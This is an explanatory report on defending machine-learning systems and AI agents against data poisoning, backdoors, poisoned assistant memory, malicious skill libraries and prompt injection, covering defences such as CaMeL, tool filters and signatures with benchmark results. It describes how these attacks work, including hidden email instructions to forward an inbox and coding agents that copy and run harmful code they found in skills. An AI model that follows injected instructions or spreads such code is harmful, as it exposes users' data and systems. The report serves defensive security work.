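One way to screen a training example is to measure how it affects the model's accuracy. Nelson and colleagues, who described the 2008 attack that used padded messages against spam filters, proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. The operator trains the filter on a small sample of trusted mail, once with the new message and once without, and compares how well the two versions sort other messages with known labels. If the new message causes noticeably more mistakes, the operator leaves it out of the training data. This works well against the padded messages because each one changes the counts of thousands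 of ordinary words.

Testing each message requires retraining the model. If the operator tests each message on five samples, 10,000 messages take 50,000 training runs. A filter that only counts words might need a hundredth of a second per run, so the whole check would take under ten minutes. With a neural network that takes an hour to train, it would take nearly six years of computing.

The check also misses poison that doesn't reduce general accuracy. Nelson and colleagues found that it failed when the attacker wanted the filter to reject one particular future message, because the trusted mail contained nothing similar. It misses backdoors for the same reason. Testing documents one at a time would also reveal nothing in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, where even 100 poisoned documents together failed to plant the backdoor.

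### Looking for outliers inside the network

A poisoned example may stand out more clearly in the model's internal activations, the same kind of numbers that Anthropic's probe uses. In the method from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the developer trains a model on the suspect data, records its activations for every example in a class, and has a program divide them into two groups.

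In BSI's traffic-sign example, the class "speed limit 100" would contain real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow sticky note. The model gives both the same label, but it recognises the speed limit signs by their digits and the stop signs by the note, so their activations tend to form separate groups. A person then looks at some pictures from the smaller group and can see at once that they are stop signs.

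For a few dozen kinds of road sign, this takes one training run and perhaps an hour of someone's time. A class may also divide naturally, for example into day and night photographs, which causes false alarms, but a person can easily dismiss these by looking at the photographs. The method works best when the poison makes up a noticeable part of a class.

Web text has no such classes. The poison is also so rare that a filter with a false positive rate of even 0.1% would flag about 155,000 harmless documents for review, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Some poison may not be visible in the text either. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to give chosen responses to chosen prompts without those prompts or responses appearing in the training data.

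### Voting over separate slices of data

A developer who can't find the poisoned data can limit how much of the model it affects. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate slices, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each example's slice depends only on its content, so adding a poisoned example changes one slice and at most one vote.

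The margin of the vote therefore guarantees that the answer will survive a certain number of poisoned images. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 30 vote "cat", 12 "dog" and 8 something else. At worst, each poisoned image turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the gap of 18 by two. After nine such images the vote is 21 to 21, and "cat" still wins if ties go to the class listed first, but a tenth could change the answer. If the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones, the guarantee covers only four, because each alteration removes an example from one slice and may add one to another, so it can change two votes.

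More slices allow larger margins but leave each model less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many training images an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Slices | Images per slice | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images survived |
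|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

With 1,000 slices, the vote is wrong on more than half of the photographs without any attack. Even the 70% accuracy in the first row is far below the roughly 95% of an ordinary classifier, partly because Levine and Feizi used an older network.

The method becomes much more usable if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, as when a company takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and uses only the labels from its own slice. With 1,000 slices, the vote was right on 89% of the photographs, and for half of the photographs it would have stayed right even with 392 false labels in the training data.

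On a harder problem, even a tiny guarantee lowers accuracy a lot. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. A single model got 52.5% of the test pictures right, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three models, each trained on its own slice of the data, and 18.3% for a vote of 16. A vote of three can tolerate at most one poisoned image, so protection against one image in 1.28 million lowers accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points.

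Computation is a smaller obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each model smaller to suit its slice of the data, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 3.7 with three slices and 2.9 with 16. Classifying 50,000 pictures took longer, rising from 14 seconds to 27 with three slices and 78 with 16.

Voting can also help when the amount of poison exceeds the guaranteed limit. When Wang and Feizi used 32 poisoned images to plant a backdoor with a large, visible trigger, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% against the 16-slice vote. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded at least 97% of the time against both.

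*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting over slices is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as much as possible from its data. Large gains would then have to come mostly from models that need fewer examples, rather than from better voting.

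This kind of guarantee is still far from practical for language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need to split the training data into at least 500 slices, even if the models trained on them all agreed. With 260 billion tokens in total, each slice would contain 520 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, 1/500 the size of the one the developer wanted.

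### Hashes for image collections

Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noticed that some of the domain names on these lists had expired, so anyone who bought one could put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. The researchers simulated an attack on this collection with 1,000 images and made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They searched for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

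The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The maintainer adds a hash to each entry in the list, and the download program discards every picture that doesn't match. This takes very little computing and stops the attack through expired domains, as long as the original picture was harmless.

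The check also discards harmless pictures, because websites resize them, crop them or save them in a new format, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues tested the check on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and keep a third of the original collection.

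A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of the pictures. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it.

After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections in the study began to publish SHA-256 hashes, among them Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they observed. This option probably matters more than the hashes themselves. Two older face collections already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when the team updated the paper.

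Many language models learn from Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles on a fixed schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an attacker can edit an article just before the program copies it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could poison up to 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring rate limits and bans. If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied corrections from trusted editors before releasing it, it would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% if it waited only five minutes. The only drawback for users is that the data would be a day older.

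### Signatures for an assistant's memory

Attackers can also poison the memory of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. If several employees share the assistant, a false statement that it stores on Monday may appear in an answer to somebody else on Friday. *SMSR*, by the independent researcher Sharma (2026), compares two ways to protect such a memory, one that checks the content of each entry and one that checks where it came from.

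The tests used 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how large an expense an employee may approve. An attacker with direct access to the database added false policies. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of cases. A filter that looked for suspicious words, unusual text and statements unlike the rest of the memory lowered this to 87% to 100%. A false spending limit looks just like a real one, so the filter has very little to detect.

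The second defence attaches a signature to every entry. When the assistant stores a memory, the server computes the signature from the text and a secret key. It ignores any entry without a valid signature. With this defence, no attack through the database succeeded. Checking a signature takes less than a millionth of a second, and the assistant answered 90% of harmless questions correctly with or without the defence.

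Signatures did not stop attacks by legitimate users, which still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. If an employee tells the assistant a false policy and the assistant stores it in the normal way, the server signs the entry. The signature proves only that the entry came through the approved route, not that it is true.

Sharma therefore added a majority vote. The assistant finds the 20 most relevant memories, then answers the question five times, each time using five of those memories drawn at random. If one of the 20 is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three contaminated draws out of five, which has a 10.4% chance of happening. In tests, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

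This protection disappears quickly as the attacker adds entries. With three poisoned entries among the 20, the upper limit rises to 68%. In a smaller memory with ten genuine entries and three poisoned ones, attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time. An operator can limit how many entries each user may add, but three is not many for an employee who uses the assistant every day.

The vote also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered the share of harmless questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. Half of the calls go to a second model, which labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. Sharma defined the correct and malicious answers in advance for the test. It is less clear how the second model would recognise a false policy in a real company without such a list. A simpler method compares the assistant's answer with and without its memories. It let through only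 3.8% of attacks in the same setting, but it offers no guarantee.

For most operators, the signatures are the part worth having. They require almost no resources, and with them in place, an attack that anyone with database access could have made requires a user account.

### Skill libraries that coding agents write themselves

Some coding agents store small programs, called skills, in a shared library and search it before writing new ones. Registries that accept skills from the public usually try to screen out malicious submissions. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this screening can miss the harmful program, because the agent may write it itself. An agent that reads a malicious skill as an example may copy the harmful code into a new skill, then save and run it. Agents based on six different models did this in 20% to 42% of 153 programming tasks.

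Wu and colleagues tested four common kinds of screen on the skills they had planted and on the copies that agents wrote.

| Screen | Planted skills caught | Agents' copies caught | Harmless library skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 85% | 8% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the attack | 25% | 7% | 8% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 2% | 1% |
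| Prompt-injection classifier | 100% | 11% | 47% |

The code scanner stops being useful if the attacker changes a single line. The injection classifier catches every planted skill but would also reject nearly half of the harmless ones, which would ruin the library for its users. Another check searched each new skill for a known harmful pattern before saving it. It kept the copies out of the library, but the agents had already run the harmful code in 49 of the 153 tasks.

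Checking who signed a skill stops outside attackers only if the registry is closed, meaning that it accepts skills only from trusted signers. A closed registry also excludes unknown programmers with useful contributions. In an open registry, the attack succeeded as often with the check as without it.

Deleting the planted skills didn't always stop the harmful code either, because later agents could copy it from earlier copies. With three of the six models, it was still spreading after five rounds. Wu and colleagues therefore propose quarantining every skill an agent writes, hiding it from other agents until a curator has reviewed and signed it. This stops the spread as long as the curators do their work well, but it defeats much of the purpose of an agent that improves its own tools, since each improvement has to wait for a person.

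A simpler measure is a short instruction telling the agent not to copy such code. It lowered the rate to 1.8% or less in the main tests, with no significant loss in completed tasks, and attacks reworded to avoid it succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the exact instruction and searched for a way around it. Nasr and colleagues broke other instruction-based defences that way. The instruction is worth adding because it adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't replace the quarantine where a stolen password would be serious.

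### When the trusted source is compromised

Hashes and signatures show that data hasn't changed since somebody vouched for it. They don't help if that person was dishonest, careless or already under attack. If a maintainer's first download contains a poisoned image, that image will pass the hash check for every later user. This can easily happen with large collections. The maintainers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its images, and on the day they published it, an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of them for less than $1,000.

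An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything. Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, but this invalidates memory entries signed with the old key. The assistant would lose those entries unless somebody reviewed them and signed them again.

Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the lists of addresses, captions and hashes in a public log, as companies that issue website security certificates already do with their certificates. A compromised maintainer then couldn't send most users one version and a chosen victim a poisoned one without leaving evidence. The log wouldn't reveal a poisoned image that everyone received.

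Provenance is still useful after such an attack, because the operator can use it to find what to remove. If every memory is labelled with the user who caused it, an operator can delete all the memories from a compromised account in minutes. For a trained model, the same record only identifies the bad data, and the developer may have to retrain the model without it.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the developer never sees the training data. Each participant's phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a server. The server averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and sends it out again. Google has used the method for its phone keyboard, so that people's messages stay on their phones. A malicious participant can train on poisoned data or send false changes.

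The simplest defence is to limit the size of each contribution. Suppose 1,000 phones take part in a round and no honest change is larger than 1 on some scale. An attacker who sends a change of 1,000 moves the average by 1, about as much as all the other phones could together. If the server shrinks every change larger than 1 down to 1, the attacker can move the average by only 0.001. This requires very little computing and no access to anyone's data. If the operator sets the limit too low, honest people with unusual data lose some of their influence.

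In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that simple, low-overhead defences of this kind are enough to make production systems highly robust. Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the participants. In a system with 100 million phones, controlling even 1% would mean compromising a million of them, which is far harder than simulating 20 malicious participants out of 100.

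Their conclusion concerns attacks that try to make the model worse for everyone. Backdoors are harder to rule out, and researchers had already disagreed about them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that limiting the size of contributions and adding a little noise stopped the backdoors it tested. *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) responded with backdoors that used inputs so rare that few honest phones had examples to correct the false behaviour. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) made such backdoors more effective by having the attacker anticipate what other participants would contribute. *SoK* (2025) set out to compare poisoning attacks and defences for federated learning in a common benchmark.

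The size limit is therefore a sensible default for a keyboard with millions of users, where the main worry is vandalism and no single phone has much influence. It does much less for ten hospitals that train a model together, because one compromised hospital would still supply a tenth of every average. But the hospitals can check one another's security and sign contracts, which a keyboard company can't do with millions of strangers.

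## Limiting what an AI agent can do with untrusted text

Hashes and signatures help only with data that somebody has vouched for. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox or a payment system, also has to read text from strangers. Training and filters stop only some of the instructions that attackers hide in such text. Engineers can instead assume that some text will eventually fool the model, and restrict what a fooled model can do.

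### Giving an agent fewer tools

The simplest restriction is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that each program should have only the privileges it needs. An agent that summarises mail needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. If it has no tool for sending mail, it can't follow an email's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The wording of the email makes no difference, because ordinary software outside the model controls which tools are available.

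A general assistant needs different tools for different tasks, so its operator may prefer to grant them task by task. In a defence called the tool filter, a model uses only the user's request to choose the tools the task needs. It does this before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent cannot use any other tools until the task ends. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested the filter on an assistant that used GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?*. It lowered the attack success rate from 57.7% to 6.8%, but also lowered benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, from 83.0% to 73.1%. The filter helps less when the task itself requires a dangerous tool, as when an agent has to send email to answer customers.

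Rules can also limit how an agent uses a tool, for example by allowing mail only to addresses inside the company. Progent is a system for writing and enforcing rules on an agent's privileges. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system of the same name, reports that agents completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks with either system. Progent let through at least 20 of 629 attacks, and SecureClaw let through 20 fewer than Progent.

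An operator can also disable an entire capability. In a series of articles that includes *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. It is much harder to steal data through an agent that lacks any one of these, so a vendor can offer a restricted mode that removes one.

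| Ability switched off | What the agent can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Research on the open web | Answers from the user's own mail and files |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Work on documents the organisation wrote itself | Web search and incoming mail |
| Communication with the outside | Read and summarise mail and files | Sending mail, posting, filling in web forms |

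Such modes are easy to understand and need no detailed rules. They don't prevent all damage, since an agent that cannot communicate may still delete files or give a false answer. They also rule out any task that requires all three abilities.

### How CaMeL sends a report

Suppose a user writes, "Send the sales report to Anna. Her address is in the meeting notes." The agent has to read the notes, which outside guests can edit, and then email a private file.

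Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Instructions in the notes therefore cannot direct the model that can act. The address still comes from the quarantined model, though, so the notes can influence where the report goes.

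CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent takes an action.

1. The privileged model, which does the planning, receives the request and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
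address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Anna's email address", notes)
report  = read_file("sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs this program line by line. It fetches the notes and attaches labels to them that record their source and who may read them. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.

3. The interpreter gives the notes and the question to the quarantined model, which has to return a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. Because the address came from the notes, it inherits their "untrusted" label.

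4. The interpreter fetches the report and labels it as private.

5. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with the operator's policy. The policy might allow private files to go only to addresses in the company directory. If Anna's address is there, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If the notes contained a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model cannot forward anything. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the notes cannot add one. If an attacker had replaced Anna's address, the program would run normally until step 5, where the policy check is the only remaining safeguard.

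Willison prefers CaMeL to a filter mainly because its interpreter does not have to recognise an attack. He considers a filter that catches 99% of injections a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading an address out of a document is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that hosts the planning model would never receive the document.

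The hard part for an ordinary organisation is writing the policies and keeping them up to date. Willison admits that he has trouble with such rules even after two decades in application security. A strict policy also produces more approval requests, which users may start accepting without reading.

The basic guarantee covers only one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) studied teams in which one agent gives work to others, and found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the team. Their version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL.

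### Tasks completed and tokens used

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. It also has 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked cases.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their own defence, a sanitizer, is a second model that deletes suspicious text from everything a tool returns.

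| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The figures for CaMeL come from its designers' paper because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them, so the 29-percentage-point difference is approximate. CaMeL's performance hardly changes under attack, while the undefended agent's drops sharply. On these figures, the undefended agent would still complete more of its users' tasks unless attackers reached about 87% of those tasks, so an operator would choose CaMeL to prevent harm rather than to get more done.

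In the table, the sanitizer has 20 points more benign utility than CaMeL and gives the same protection, but the attacks were fixed, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. An attacker can try to fool the sanitizer, as Nasr and colleagues did with other filters, whereas CaMeL's fixed plan does not depend on whether the model recognises the attack.

Other tests show how much the loss depends on the model and the set-up. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, which used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, half as many as with Progent. The loss is smaller with newer models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest,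 GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

According to its designers' paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), CaMeL also needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A task that normally uses 20,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million would cost 5 cents without CaMeL and 14 cents with it. For most office work, the extra 9 cents matter much less than the tasks the agent can no longer complete.

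### When the next step depends on the text

CaMeL works best when the user's request already determines the steps, as with Anna's report. It has trouble with a request such as "go through my inbox and deal with whatever people need". One message may ask for a meeting and another for a refund, but the planning model has to write its program before the agent reads the messages. The program can include branches for expected cases, such as one action for invoices under $1,000 and another for larger ones, but the text of a message cannot introduce a new kind of action. The agent's safety depends on this restriction, so a better planning model can only partly make up for it.

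Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to this early commitment. Sometimes an agent learns that it needs another step only after seeing a result, and an ordinary agent would then take that step. In other failures, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued with the wrong figures. The planning model also has to know the exact format of each tool's output before it can write code that uses it. Developers can solve this problem by documenting the formats once.

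Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without data policies, so the losses they measured come from planning ahead. The policy checks can add further losses. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without the checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model.

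Many reasonable requests conflict with the policies. A user may want the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, or to find a friend's payment details on a website and send the friend $50. In both cases, an untrusted document supplies the payment details, which is what the policies are meant to stop. Similar rules in another system, TypeGuard, reduced the number of completed Slack tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21.

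The checks added little protection in this test. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack required a tool that would not normally appear in the plan, so planning ahead was usually enough. Against CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, 4 of 382 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 357 succeeded with them on. A bank would probably accept the loss of function to prevent that 1%, especially since attackers who adapt to the defence might succeed more often, but a user who asks an agent to sort receipts might not.

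Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks in their own agent, Randori. Before reading any outside data, its planning model can write exceptions into the program that allow particular untrusted values in sensitive actions. Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Without these exceptions, it completed 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user told the agent to pay whatever a file specified. A real bill and a forged one in the same file have the same recorded source, so a person or another system has to judge the bill itself.

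Another approach keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model reads each result before deciding what to do next. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the model writes its actions in a programming language whose type system rejects code that would send protected data to a forbidden place. The system, TACIT, blocked all but one of the AgentDojo injections. In that case, the agent correctly booked the user's hotel but quoted a review that mentioned another hotel. TACIT removes the awkward division between planning and reading, but it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, so these results do not show that it makes an agent more useful.

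### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Agents that use screenshots to operate a computer by clicking and typing are harder to protect this way. They normally choose each action based on a screenshot taken after the previous one. CaMeL's planning model must not be given screenshots, because a web page or advertisement in them might contain instructions. It therefore has to plan without information about whether a browser is open or a cookie banner is covering the page.

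Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, solved this with plans that contain a branch for each situation likely to arise. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call compares the description with the situations in the plan, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. A plan to find the monthly forecast for Manchester, for example, first checks whether a browser is open and then whether it shows a weather site, and includes steps for each answer. The planning model's standing instructions cover routines that many tasks share, such as closing cookie banners and retrying failed clicks.

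These plans average 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses, but the branches help complete many more tasks. Foerster and colleagues took 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small computer-use model, could complete without a defence. Within three attempts, it completed 11 of them with ordinary CaMeL plans and 35 with the branching plans.

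The full test used OSWorld, a collection of 369 computer tasks, 339 of which software can check automatically. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of these in one attempt each. With it, the model completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 within five. The headline result, that large models keep up to 57% of their performance, therefore depends on allowing five attempts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defence, because the undefended agent would probably also fail some of the 109 on a second try.

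The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models has a similar problem, because it compares three defended attempts with one undefended attempt. With one attempt each, UI-TARS completed 60 of the 339 tasks undefended and 51 with the defence, even though a much larger model wrote its plans in the defended runs. The first-attempt figures are more relevant to someone who just wants a document edited, because repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded, and a failed attempt may leave half-finished changes behind.

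The success rate depends heavily on the planning model. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 within five attempts and Grok-4 completed 10, while seven other models each completed 4 to 6. Tasks that require exploration remain difficult for all of them. In one, the agent must open the natural products database on drugs.com, which is reached through a list of drug categories. A person would click around until they found it, but the planning model has to predict the route.

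CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on these 17 tasks. Its cost rose by more than that, because output tokens, which are usually more expensive, rose about 35-fold. The tasks cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents each for up to five attempts. A version based on Microsoft's Fides system plans one step at a time. It had a similar success rate in a separate test, but used 29.6 times as many tokens and cost $76.

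A fixed plan prevents a web page from adding new steps, but it still relies on the vision model's output. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried two redundancy checks. The first compares this output with the page's underlying structure. The second also has an independent model compare it with the screenshot.

Neither check is a usable defence in its current form. Both mistook real cookie banners for fakes, and because these banners appear on a large share of European websites, such errors would interrupt ordinary browsing. In up to five runs of each of the 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised a false alarm on 4 tasks and the stronger version on 3. Each check raised false alarms on three of the eight browser tasks, and the first also mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. The first check caught only 6 of 10 deliberate fakes, and the stronger version caught 5. The stronger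 version also raised total token use to 6.6 times that of the undefended agent, and the total cost to $18.37.

### False evidence without any instructions

Restricting actions does little to protect an agent that only searches the web and gives advice. An attacker can mislead such an agent with false facts, without hidden instructions. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it.

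Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, studied this problem in a closed copy of the web with about 72,000 real pages. They added 770 pages that promoted invented brands, in three increasingly convincing versions. The first praised the product, the second placed the praise in an ordinary-looking guide or ranking, and the third added apparent support such as ratings and certificates. Ten models then answered 120 shopping questions, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt telling them to be cautious about what they read.

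The cautious prompt made all ten models more robust but less useful when the false pages were present. The table shows four of them. The first two columns give how often a model recommended an invented brand once it had come across it, for the most convincing version of the pages. The usefulness scores, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 2, are averages over all three versions.

| Model | Fooled, standard prompt | Fooled, cautious prompt | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, cautious | Extra tokens |
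|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.6% | 33.3% | 1.69 | 1.42 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 42.9% | 1.74 | 1.59 | 28% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35.9% | 18.8% | 1.72 | 1.56 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65.1% | 46.8% | 1.57 | 1.56 | 18% |

Across the ten models, the prompt increased token use by 24.5% on average and added about two searches or page visits per question. The trade-off was good for Kimi-K3 and poor for GPT-5.6 Sol. The loss of usefulness ranged from 0.01, which is negligible, to 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. When there were no false pages, the prompt lowered usefulness in five models, raised it in four and left one unchanged. An AI shop assistant that rarely encounters planted evidence might therefore lose very little usefulness, though it would still use more tokens.

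The cautious prompt did not solve the problem, because agents still checked claims against an independent source in only about 17% of cases, up from 2% without it. Agents given this prompt still recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of cases with the plainest pages and 38.6% with the most convincing. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped in the two models Bi and colleagues tested this way. For Qwen3.8-27B with the cautious prompt, it reduced the share of bad recommendations from 43.3% to 23.5%.

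### BSI's baseline

When the security company Sophos published its advice on containing attacks, it reported that no mainstream agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Most operators therefore have to combine simpler measures.

BSI's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* (November 2025) is a guide to such measures for developers and IT security officers. BSI collected the measures from public sources and checked that they already exist in available tools or software libraries, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). The guide includes a checklist for choosing among them.

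ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs* lists three measures in the baseline that BSI suggests as a starting point. The first, minimising the model's privileges, is least privilege under another name. The second is labelling data and actions, which gives the system a basis for deciding whether a piece of data should influence an action. The third is structured prompts, which keep the developer's instructions and outside data in clearly separate parts of the prompt.

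Withholding privileges from an agent protects the user even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, and so do labels if software outside the model enforces them. Structured prompts are less reliable because they only help the model distinguish instructions from data, and Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting, which relies on the same idea. Structured prompts add little overhead, so they are still worth using, but they do not justify giving an agent more permissions.

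BSI says the choice of further measures depends on the use case, the available resources and the risk that the organisation will accept. It also recommends design patterns for the system as a whole. In June 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations described several that are meant to limit agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). This restriction is sensible for most company agents because they have only a few jobs to do.

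An agent that summarises public reports, for example, has no secrets to leak and needs no tool for sending anything, so the baseline is probably enough. An agent that pays invoices is riskier because it has to act on documents from outside. Its operator can keep a list of suppliers' bank accounts and have the payment software reject any other account. Regular suppliers would notice no difference, and changing the account number on an invoice would not redirect the payment to an unlisted account. An employee would have to confirm a new supplier's account before the agent could pay its first invoice.

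## Asking a person to approve, and the limits of attention

In an approval step, the system shows a flagged input or a risky action to a person and continues only if that person agrees, so an attacker has to fool the person as well as the model. The person may also know something that the agent and its filters don't. For example, an employee who confirms a new supplier's bank account may know whether the firm ordered anything from that supplier.

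Security staff usually review flagged inputs, while users approve the actions of their own agents. Staff can take their time but often don't know what the user wanted. The user knows, but is busy with other work and wants the task finished.

### Where a person can help

Berghoff and colleagues name biometric identification and automated driving as uses of AI where failures can be disastrous. A person can help much more with biometric identification than with driving. At an automated border gate, software compares each traveller's face with the passport photograph. A mask may fool the software, but a guard standing nearby will see at once that the traveller is wearing one. The guard can then check the passport by hand, which delays the traveller by a few minutes.

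A fully autonomous car may have nobody watching the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 28 metres a second. If a passenger needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, the car will have travelled about 140 metres by then, probably well past the altered road sign.

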